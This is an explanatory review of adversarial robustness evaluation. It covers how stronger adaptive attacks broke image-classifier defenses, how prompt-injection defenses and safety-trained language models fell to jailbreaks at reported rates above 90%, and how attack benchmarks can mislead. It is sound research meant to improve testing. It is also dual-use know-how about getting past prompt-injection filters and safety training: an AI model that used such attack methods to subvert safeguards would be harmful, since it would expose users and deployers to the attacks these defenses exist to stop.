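Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, around this way of scoring. The table shows the robust accuracy they measured for three image classifiers, here labeled X, Y and Z:

| Attack | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.82% | 81.30% | 79.28% |
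| Gradient attack, usual objective | 69.62% | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| Gradient attack, objective unaffected by score size | 29.73% | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| Search for the smallest change that works | 29.10% | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Black-box random search | 66.77% | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| Worst result for each image | 26.93% | 40.22% | 18.50% |

Someone who ran only the usual gradient attack on Y would have wrongly concluded that attacks barely affect it. On X, the two best attacks were almost equally effective, but combining all four lowered robust accuracy by another two points because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. On Z, the search for the smallest change found nothing, and the best single attack was the one that doesn't use gradients.

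Older attacks are still worth running alongside adaptive ones. In a few of AutoDojo's tests, mostly against weak defenses, its adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static one. But combining attacks helps only if they fail for different reasons. If gradient masking stops all of them, even the lowest robustness estimate will be far too high.

### Checks that expose a failed search

Evaluators can often tell that a search has failed without finding a better one, because a working attack has to behave in certain ways. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list several checks:

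- An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. Doubling an already sufficient number of steps should make no difference.
- Allowing larger changes should never lower the success rate. With unlimited changes it should reach 100%, since the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another category.
- An attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as a black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs. The table shows Z failing this check.
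- Random guessing should not find inputs that a gradient attack misses, as it would in the staircase example.

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a model that passes the black-box check. A classifier trained on attack images kept 47% accuracy against a gradient attack and 51% against a gradient-free one. The gradient-free attack succeeded and the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images.

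Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into six automatic indicators, each with a suggested remedy. Four flag missing gradients, scores that jump when the input barely changes, successful attacks that the program discarded, and searches that stopped while still improving. The other two flag attacks that work on a stand-in model but not on the real target, and attacks that fail even with unlimited changes to the input. No indicator fired in sound evaluations of a plain network and of one trained against attacks.

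They then ran two of AutoAttack's components on six published classifiers that were supposed to be robust. For each classifier, the attacks failed on at least two of the ten images checked, even when they could change the images without limit. The classifiers' measured robustness may therefore be too high, though this doesn't prove that they are weak. Pintor and colleagues also warn that an evaluation with no flags can still miss a stronger attack, since the indicators detect only known problems.

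Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack more directly by running it on a model they know can be fooled. They keep most of the defended network but replace its last layer, so that at least one permitted change to each image is certain to fool the new version. For one published defense, the original attack found such a change only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network in a state that changed its behavior during the attack. With that fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time on the modified network, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

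Of the 13 published evaluations examined, 11 failed the test. The two that passed were also flawed. One was the evaluation that pushed images away from the predicted label, a mistake the test can't catch because the modified classifier's initial prediction is always correct. In the other, random guessing found a planted image more than 75% of the time, so passing the test showed little. Several attacks that failed the test still broke defenses, and those results are valid. But when such an attack doesn't break a defense, that is little evidence that the defense is robust.

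Some of these checks are hard to apply to language models. Rando and colleagues note that researchers rarely limit what an attacker may type into a chatbot, so evaluators have no obvious way to loosen the limits and see whether success reaches 100%. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that high costs will discourage retesting by outside researchers, which exposed many faulty image defenses. Evaluators can still run an attack on the undefended model to see whether it works at all. The static attack set in AutoDojo failed this check on Claude Haiku 4.5.

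## What stronger attacks later found in defenses that had looked robust

Since 2017, several teams have retested published defenses with stronger attacks. The work on image classifiers, mostly done from 2017 to 2022, is the longest record of how defenses fare after they pass their first tests. The teams chose which defenses to test in different ways, and this affects how far their results generalize to other defenses.

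In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting attack images. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defense developers who tried adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Defenses kept failing even as more developers tried these attacks.

### Every eligible defense at one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested defenses from nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They included every defense that was claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, except two that came with mathematical proofs. They also left out one defense that was claimed to protect only against attackers without full access.

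Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking. Six of those failed completely and one partially. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, had a published robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, but the new attack reduced it to 0%. Accuracy also fell from over 60% to 0% for a group of image-cleaning steps, from 32.8% to 0% for random resizing and padding, and from 46% to 9% for PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to make suspicious images more typical before classifying them.

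The attack partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator. It succeeded 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues argue that the remaining accuracy came from a flaw in the replacement step, and that a perfect version would have had 0% accuracy under attack.

The two defenses that held were both forms of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attack images as well as ordinary ones. The standard form, by Madry and colleagues, generates new attack images throughout training and kept 47% accuracy. The other kept 15%, against a published figure of 16%. Its developers had claimed little because they had already tested it with a strong attack. Standard adversarial training scores over 70% when the attacker is limited to the same small changes as in the second defense's test.

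### Defenses that came with adaptive tests

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from three major conferences, and all thirteen did worse than their developers had claimed. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of them. The attacks could change each pixel by up to about 8/255, except against ensemble diversity, where the limit was about a third of that.

| Defense | Original tests | Later attack |
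|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, checking another classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, classifying by itself | 55% | 37% |

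Some of the accuracy in the last column comes from adversarial training rather than the defense. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, was applied to an adversarially trained model that scored 42.5% alone, so it added only about 1.4 points. In the original tests, it appeared to add more than 14. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, lowered accuracy, since the same network scores over 40% with adversarial training alone.

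Three other defenses, whose results don't fit in the table, also did poorly against later attacks. One detector had caught 71.4% of attack images in its developers' tests but caught none from a later attack. EMPIR, a group of low-precision networks, had a published accuracy of 13.5% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1 of the brightness range. A later attack cut its accuracy to 1.5%, even though that attack could change pixels by less than a third as much. A defense for speech recognition raised the median change needed to fool the system only from 41 units of sound amplitude to 46.

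A defense for handwritten digit recognition reportedly kept over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels. This was implausible even before a stronger attack was tested, because earlier research had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. The stronger attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses before publishing. Twelve teams replied and confirmed the results, and the thirteenth didn't respond.

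### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Designing a separate attack for each defense takes a lot of work. Croce and Hein instead ran AutoAttack, with its settings fixed in advance, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They used the developers' own models when available and otherwise retrained the models from published code. Several developers didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code, so the sample leaves out defenses that nobody else could run.

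Of the 49 models without random components, 48 scored below their published accuracy. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The other model scored 52.84%, compared with a published 52.81%, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized defenses. Accuracy fell in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

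The highest published accuracies were among the least reliable. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 25 models on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255. The five highest published accuracies were 68.7%, 66.9%, 62.5%, 60.6% and 58.6%. Four of these fell to between 27% and 37%, below the 44% of standard adversarial training. The other fell only from 62.5% to 59.5%, which made it the best of the 25. Only five of the other 20 models lost more than 10 points. This pattern resembles the winner's curse, but the inflated figures came mainly from weak attacks rather than luck.

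RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. Its top entries are therefore selected for being models on which AutoAttack often failed. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) retested 45 of the leaderboard's top defenses as of January 2022. It used combinations of attacks that a program chose using two older models, which ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards.

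The new combinations beat the best known result for 29 of the 45 defenses, but usually only slightly. For each of the top ten CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, accuracy was less than 0.1 percentage points below the AutoAttack figure, a difference of fewer than 10 images out of 10,000. Luck therefore had almost no effect on these scores. The test is weaker evidence against a shared blind spot, because the new program could also use three of AutoAttack's four attacks.

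In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) presented Adaptive AutoAttack, a program that adapts its attack to each defense. It tries different attacks, objectives and settings, and removes or replaces parts of the network that obstruct the search. They tested it on 24 models, five from the top of RobustBench and the rest chosen for variety.

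The program's results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's on the five leaderboard models, all of which are based on adversarial training. It fooled ten of the other 19 models on 3% to 51% more of the images than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack's robustness figures therefore seem reliable for ordinary adversarial training but can be far too high for unusual designs.

The largest gap was for a defense that rejects images when the classifier isn't confident. Its accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, the standard tool, but the defense's developers had already reduced it to 36.9% with an adaptive attack. The new program combined eight attacks and reduced it to 26.87%.

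Results for k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest signals in each network layer, also depended heavily on the attack. Its adversarially trained version had a published accuracy of about 50%. AutoAttack measured 18.5% in Croce and Hein's test and 5.4% in Yao and colleagues' test, and Adaptive AutoAttack reached 2.3%. Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0.16% with an attack designed by hand. With changes limited to 4/255, Yao and colleagues' program measured 63.56% under its usual time limit, but 17.70% when each attack could spend up to 30 seconds per image.

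Four of their 24 models combined an existing model with an extra defense, and these four supplied three of the ten large gains. In one combination, the extra defense appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.15% to 15.27%. Adaptive AutoAttack then measured 5.24%, so nearly all the apparent improvement was an artifact of the weaker attack. However, the team chose which combinations to build, so the overall count partly reflects those choices.

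### Language models

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses they considered representative and practical. They built two AI agents from small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and drew 100 test cases at random from a benchmark of 1,054. Two of the defenses didn't suit the Llama agent's input format, so the researchers tested only six on that agent.

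Ordinary injected instructions succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent. Most defenses lowered these rates, and the largest drop was from 56% to 12%. Adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense on both agents.

The rise in attack success against the Llama agent, from 9% to over 50%, can't measure how badly the defenses failed, because the first attack used plain instructions and the second added text that a program had optimized with full access to the model. Zhan and colleagues report a better comparison for two defenses, with optimized text in both cases. The table gives attack success rates when the optimization ignored the defense and when it accounted for it.

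| Defense | Agent | Defense ignored | Defense taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for unnatural text | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording of outside text | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording of outside text | Llama | 8% | 54% |

Adapting the attacks added between 26 and 52 points. Zhan and colleagues implemented the defenses themselves and tested them separately, so their results provide little evidence about combinations of defenses or larger models.

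Nasr and colleagues, whose paper came out in October 2025 and went on to the USENIX Security conference in 2026, tested twelve defenses for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

| Approach | Defense | Success rate of adaptive attack |
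|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attack examples | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
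| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Attacks from a static set had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether the same suspicious actions appear. This defense depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works. To defeat Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get past a detector and also make the model do a different task. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

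Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. The human attackers were credited with a success if any one of them succeeded, so their 100% rate doesn't measure how often a typical attacker would succeed. The contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but these counts don't show which defense is stronger without the number of attempts on each.

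The attackers had large amounts of computation because the question was whether a defense could be broken at all. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary chips can defeat it in a day. This is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but a company deciding whether to install a filter also cares how many casual attacks it stops. The researchers accept that filters are useful for this, but the success rates of their own attacks give little information about it. They also warn against using those rates to rank the twelve defenses, since the tests differed.

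### What "twelve of twelve" shows

Twelve successful attacks refute twelve claims of robustness, however Nasr and colleagues chose the defenses, but they don't show what share of all defenses would fail. If the twelve were a random sample from a large pool, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 22% of the defenses in that pool hold. But the team chose the defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, not at random.

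Suppose 40 of 100 published defenses are robust and 60 are weak. Twelve chosen at random would all be weak only about once in 750 tries. Now suppose experts read all 100 papers and mark 60 defenses that look breakable, 55 of which are in fact weak. Twelve chosen at random from the marked defenses would all be weak about 31% of the time. Experts who are good at spotting weak defenses can therefore break every one they pick even when many in the pool are robust.

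We don't know how much this happened in the studies. Tramèr and colleagues recorded varying expectations for some of the thirteen defenses they studied. They thought the defense for handwritten digits would be easy to break, and ME-Net seemed too similar to defenses that had already failed. But they chose another defense partly because it strengthened an earlier one and looked like a strong candidate, and they initially believed that asymmetrical adversarial training would resist their attacks, so they don't seem to have been looking only for easy targets.

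They reported every defense they had initially selected, so the results can't have influenced the selection, though their expectations could have. They also wanted each defense to illustrate a distinct idea, so when two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. Twenty defenses with a common flaw would therefore count once, as would a single defense with an unusual strength. This makes the thirteen-of-thirteen result a better description of a range of ideas than of the typical published defense.

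Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to show that current evaluations give misleading results. Well-known defenses with published attack success rates near zero suit this purpose, but they are also the defenses on which earlier attacks had failed. Some regression to the mean is likely in such a group, but it can't explain much of a rise from 2% to 96%, because repeating a static attack with a true success rate anywhere near 2% would not produce 96%. The size of the rise is good evidence that the original tests were inadequate for these defenses, but much weaker evidence of how far the new attacks would outperform the old ones on other models.

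Athalye and colleagues' study gives the best basis for estimating a failure rate because it tested every eligible defense from one conference. Seven of nine (78%) failed at least partially. One of the seven was a method for recognizing attack images, and its developers said they never intended it as a defense. Without it, the count is six of eight. If we instead keep it and add the two defenses with proofs, assuming they would have held, the count is seven of eleven. Nine papers are also few to generalize from. If we treat them as a sample of similar papers from other conferences, the 95% range for the failure rate is about 40% to 97%.

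A single count of "broken" defenses also depends on what counts as failure, and it hides how far each defense's accuracy fell. In Croce and Hein's much larger set, 98% of the non-randomized models fell short of their published accuracy, but only 27% fell short by more than 10 points. Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen defenses include some whose accuracy dropped to zero and one whose accuracy dropped from 57% to 44%.

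### What held

Adversarial training is the main image defense that held up under stronger attacks, though its measured accuracy under attack fell somewhat. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from a published 47.04% to 44.04%. A later model by Carmon and colleagues, which used additional training data, fell from 62.5% to 59.53% under AutoAttack and 59.51% under Adaptive AutoAttack. The best attack on it that Liu and colleagues list from before their own study lowered it to 59.38%. Across these three attacks, the model's accuracy fell by about three points, nearly all of them under AutoAttack.

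This protection is far from complete. When attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the top CIFAR-10 model that Liu and colleagues tested classified only 66.53% of images correctly, compared with 92.23% of ordinary images. Athalye and colleagues note that training on one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. On ImageNet, which has many more categories and larger pictures, a model with a published accuracy of 33.38% fell to 27.6% under AutoAttack, even with a smaller limit of 4/255.

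Certified defenses offer stronger evidence because they come with a proof that, for certain images, no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. The proof sets a lower limit on robust accuracy, which no attack can do. Croce and Hein tested one certified model on handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range. Its published accuracy under attack was 96.38%, and AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%. The certificate guaranteed at least 93.32%, so no attack within the same limits could lower the accuracy by more than another 0.64 points.

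A certified defense guarantees robustness only against the stated kind and size of change. This guarantee was easier to obtain for small images of digits than for photographs. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defenses could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could make large changes.

None of the twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested held up comparably well. PIGuard did best among the four filters, but the automated attack still got past it 71% of the time.

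## How attacks and defenses are tuned to each other

Research on attacking language models tends to go through a cycle:

1. Researchers publish an attack that works on many current models.
2. Developers train new models to resist it, or test new defenses against it and publish the ones that stop it.
3. The attack then rarely works on the newer models and defenses.
4. Researchers with a new attack use those resistant models to show that it is an improvement.

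In the fourth step, researchers choose models as targets because the old attack fails on them. Developers have already prepared these models for that attack, so its failure is weak evidence of how they would fare against other attacks.

*Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025), an example of the second step, trains models to reason about safety as they answer and tests them with three published attacks, using prompts made for other models. Developers may also block one particular prompt. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a popular hand-written prompt worked 90% of the time on Vicuna, an early open-weight chatbot, but never on Llama 2 or the GPT models. OpenAI had probably patched the GPT models against the prompt because it was so popular.

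### A model trained against one attack

Mazeika and colleagues built a defense called R2D2 to go with HarmBench. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests while GCG, a gradient-based attack, kept searching for new prompts that would get past it. They chose GCG because it had worked best on robust models such as Llama 2. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison for R2D2 because it comes from the same base model but didn't get this training. The table gives attack success rates on R2D2, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat.

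| Attack | Where its prompts come from | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Gradient search | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | People | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | A language model | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | A language model that revises its attempts | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
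| TAP | A language model that revises its attempts | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 resisted gradient attacks very well, including ones it hadn't trained on, and did fairly well against genetic search and human-written prompts. It did much worse against prompts written by another language model. TAP, one such attack, kept over 90% of its success rate. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested training on several kinds of attack.

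R2D2 still had the third-lowest average attack success rate among the open-source models, but this average depends on the mix of attacks. R2D2 averages 2.7% over the benchmark's seven gradient-based methods and 31.4% over the other nine, while Llama 2 7B Chat averages 13.8% and 4.2%. R2D2 would therefore rank as safer than Llama 2 7B Chat on a benchmark with only gradient-based attacks, but far less safe on one without them.

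The choice of model affects the ranking of attacks just as much. GCG beats TAP by 3 points on Zephyr and by 23 on Llama 2 7B Chat, but TAP beats GCG by 55 on R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues ran both attacks on 19 models. GCG averages 54.3% and TAP 51.2%, and TAP is ahead on only five models. A paper that compared the two only on R2D2 would report TAP as a large improvement over GCG, even though TAP does slightly worse on average across the 19 models.

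Two months after HarmBench came out, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reported a 100% success rate on R2D2, using an attack tailored to that model. The attack's lead over earlier ones clearly depends on the baseline, although rates from different papers are not strictly comparable. It is about 94 points ahead of GCG, which R2D2 was trained to resist, but only about 39 points ahead of TAP.

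### Tuned attacks and untuned baselines

Attacks have settings, such as how long to search and where to start, and the best settings differ between models. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that GCG became harder to run on models trained against it, and used different settings for different models. People who develop a new attack usually tune its settings to the resistant model, because they try the attack on that model until it works. They have less reason to tune the baselines.

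Giving every attack the same budget doesn't fully solve this. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gave its baselines the same 300 steps, four target models and scoring as its new attack. That comparison is more careful than many, but it mostly left the baselines at their released default settings, which their developers had chosen before the comparison existed.

Suppose an old attack's default settings suit 80 of 100 models, and it succeeds 60% of the time on those. On the other 20 it succeeds only 5% of the time, though it would reach 60% there too with better settings. A new attack, tuned to each model, succeeds 60% of the time on all 100. The old attack averages 49% across all 100 models, so the new one leads by 11 points. On the 20 models where the old attack does badly, the new one leads by 55 points. Both leads come entirely from tuning, but testing only on those 20 models makes the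 new attack's lead look five times as large.

Unlike the winner's curse, this false lead doesn't shrink when someone reruns the old attack on new requests, because the attack's settings are still wrong for those models. Measuring the real lead requires retuning the old attack. After tuning the older attacks too, *Claudini* (2026) reports success rates on one resistant model of 100% for a new attack and 82% for the best older one.

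The number of tries is also a setting, and changing it can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna using 50 harmful requests. One repeatedly rewords the request, and the other, DeepInception, puts it inside a fictional story. With up to 25 responses per request, rewording succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception, with only one response, succeeded on 32%. When each could use up to five, rewording fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The second comparison also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

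He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave each attack the same number of calls to the target model and found that the rankings still changed depending on how many calls were allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that just sends many random variations of a prompt. After 100 calls, the random variations led by 96% to 91.5%. Which result matters more depends on the attacker. Five calls may be more realistic against a company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, while 100 are easy for someone running the model on their own computer.

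### The same attacks on ten models

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers. They checked each rebuilt attack by repeating one published result, usually on the newest GPT model in the original paper's main results. On average, the rebuilt attacks came within 0.3 points of the published success rates, although individual attacks missed by up to 20. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge.

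Those published rates average 84%. The rebuilt attacks averaged only 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

The published results for 28 of the 30 attacks were on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. GPT-4o was one of the easiest models to attack in the shared test, with an average success rate of 74.5%. The newest GPT model in the main results for attacks from the last three months of 2025 was still GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. So attack papers don't always pick the most resistant models, and some may overstate an attack's success rate by testing it on an easy one.

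How well an attack works also depends on the model, which averages don't show. Six of the 30 attacks, including TAP, never succeeded on GPT-5.1. The most successful attack, JAIL-CON-CIT, had a 94% success rate on GPT-5.1 but never succeeded on gpt-oss-120b. A new attack with a 50% success rate on both models would beat TAP by 50 points on GPT-5.1. It would trail JAIL-CON-CIT by 44 points on GPT-5.1 and beat it by 50 points on gpt-oss-120b.

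The ranking of whole families of attacks can also reverse between target models. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts using the model's replies averaged 71.5%, against 45% for attacks that generate many candidates and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, the averages were 26.8% and 50.9%, respectively. Researchers who tested only GPT-4 and researchers who tested only GPT-5.1 would draw opposite conclusions about whether feedback from the target helps.

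Fang and colleagues ran every attack with the settings from its original paper, and most of those settings came from work on older models. The attacks' low success rates on GPT-5.1 may therefore partly reflect poor tuning.

### Falling success rates on newer models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found generally lower success rates on newer models. They take this as a sign that safety training has improved.

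When an attack needed a model to help build its prompts, Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini wherever they could, to save money and treat the attacks alike. Newer models therefore faced prompts fitted to older ones. The newer models' safety may well have improved, but success rates could also fall because the prompts were outdated, even if an attacker who built new prompts for each model would succeed as often as before.

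Even *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which sets out five rules for fair comparisons, represents GCG with a static set of five attack strings. Two come from the GCG developers' collection, one from a search on Vicuna-7B, and two from searches on Llama2-7B.

Huang and colleagues mention that success rates can also be low because small models sometimes can't follow a complicated attack prompt well enough to produce a harmful answer. This is unlikely to explain the decline, because if newer models are more capable, they should follow such prompts better and success rates should rise.

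To separate staleness from better safety, someone would have to build prompts on newer models as well and test both sets of prompts on both generations. The table shows what each explanation would predict in a simple case with invented success rates:

| Prompts built on | Tested on | If only staleness matters | If only safety has improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | Older model | 60% | 60% |
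| Older model | Newer model | 20% | 20% |
| Newer model | Older model | 20% | 60% |
| Newer model | Newer model | 60% | 20% |

Huang and colleagues' results correspond to the first two rows, where the explanations predict the same thing. The most useful addition would be the test in the bottom row. The attacker would need the same budget on both models, and would have to retune the attack's settings as well as generate new prompts. Otherwise, a low success rate on the newer model could come from an attack poorly tuned to it.

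In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 62 attacks that had each succeeded on one of these models and replayed them three times on every model. The attacks worked 67.2% of the time on the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% of the time on the other two. The 67.2% comes from new runs, so luck in the original runs doesn't inflate it. A fixed attack can evidently lose most of its effectiveness on another model.

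Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. If poor fit were the only cause, we would expect low rates in both directions, so GPT-5.4 was probably also harder to attack in these scenarios, although the 36 replays came from just 12 attacks. The decline that Huang and colleagues found could likewise have both causes.

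An attack's age is a poor guide to whether it still works, so researchers have to run it to find out. In He and colleagues' tests on gpt-oss-120b, an attack from November 2023 called ReNeLLM succeeded on 97% of requests within 100 calls, while DeepInception, from the same month, never succeeded. ReNeLLM writes new prompts for each request, whereas DeepInception had eight fixed templates. Fixed templates alone don't explain DeepInception's failure, because CodeAttack also had eight and reached 83.5%.

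The 97% may be somewhat too high. Huang and colleagues found that attacks that reword a request can drift from the original question, so the model willingly answers a different one. They think this is why several attacks scored far lower than in their original papers when the judge required a complete answer to the original question.

In an extreme example of how much the judge matters, Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. Its success rate was 96% under a judge that only checked for refusal phrases and 2.7% under a language model that judged the content. When they reviewed 50 of the responses from Vicuna, 31 just translated the request back into English. Someone who compared an old paper's rate under the first judge with a new rate under the second might conclude that models had become much safer. Huang and colleagues used one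 judge for all 12 models, so a change of judge can't explain the decline they reported.

### One round or fifteen

Jain and colleagues also measured what happens when an attacker can learn from its failures. Their benchmark, which they presented at ICML 2026, has 21 scenarios in which a model does a task while an attacker controls part of the input. In one, the attacker tries to get the model to reveal a password. The attacker is also a language model and has up to 15 rounds. It sees how the defending model responded in earlier rounds, but the defending model doesn't remember them.

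Each of the three models attacked all three, for a total of 945 contests. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Defending model | First round only | Up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

These figures alone don't show that adapting helped, because 15 rounds also give the attacker 15 chances. An attack with an independent 1% chance of success in each round would succeed at least once in 15 rounds about 14% of the time, which is close to Gemini's result. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence because all attackers had 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't see them succeeded in none.

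The benchmark's design probably makes the gap between one round and 15 larger than it would be on other tasks. When Jain and colleagues revised their draft scenarios, they aimed for ones where attacks could succeed over several rounds, which was reasonable for a benchmark meant to study adaptation.

Jain and colleagues then tried a defense in six of the scenarios, adding a paragraph that told the model to trust the main task over later text that contradicted it. Overall, attack success fell from 40.7% to 25.9%, but the effect was as uneven as R2D2's. Successes fell from 13 of 45 to none in a scenario where the attacker forges a change to a paper's review scores, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario.

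## How test sets are built from the questions a model gets wrong

Attack papers seldom explain how the targets were chosen, but people who build question sets from a model's failures usually publish their procedure. Depending on the procedure, they may discard a wrong answer option, a question, or a whole task that turned out too easy. Procedures also differ in whether the filter model keeps learning while the test is being built, which affects its score on the finished test.

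### Replacing wrong endings until a classifier can't spot them

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives one caption, the first words of the next caption, and four possible endings. The right ending is normally the real one. Good wrong endings are harder to get, because people who write wrong answers leave patterns in length and word choice that reveal which answers are wrong.

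A language model therefore wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each caption, and the procedure kept nine of them at a time. In each round, the procedure trained a classifier on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones, then ran it on the other 20%. A machine-written ending was too easy if the classifier scored it below the real one, and the procedure replaced up to two such endings per question with candidates that the classifier scored higher. Over many rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then removed endings that were gibberish or better than the real one.

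The filter combined four small networks that looked only at style, such as sentence length and common words. Zellers and colleagues limited it to style because style shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video. People scored 88% on the finished questions, while the best models of the time scored below 60%. Soon afterwards, the language model BERT scored over 86%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had scored so well on SWAG. When they hid the caption and showed BERT just the endings, its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it still scored 60.4%, so vocabulary alone gave away most of the answers. SWAG's filter had been too weak to detect these patterns, but a stronger filter wasn't enough by itself. When BERT filtered endings from SWAG's language model, its accuracy never fell below about 75%,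 because too few of the endings resembled human writing.

HellaSwag therefore used a better language model to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them. It also added questions based on how-to articles. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on the result, higher than any other model tested. The filter model could score this well because its mistakes were not determined in advance. The procedure retrained BERT from the same starting point in every round, and the copy used for the final test had been trained on the finished questions.

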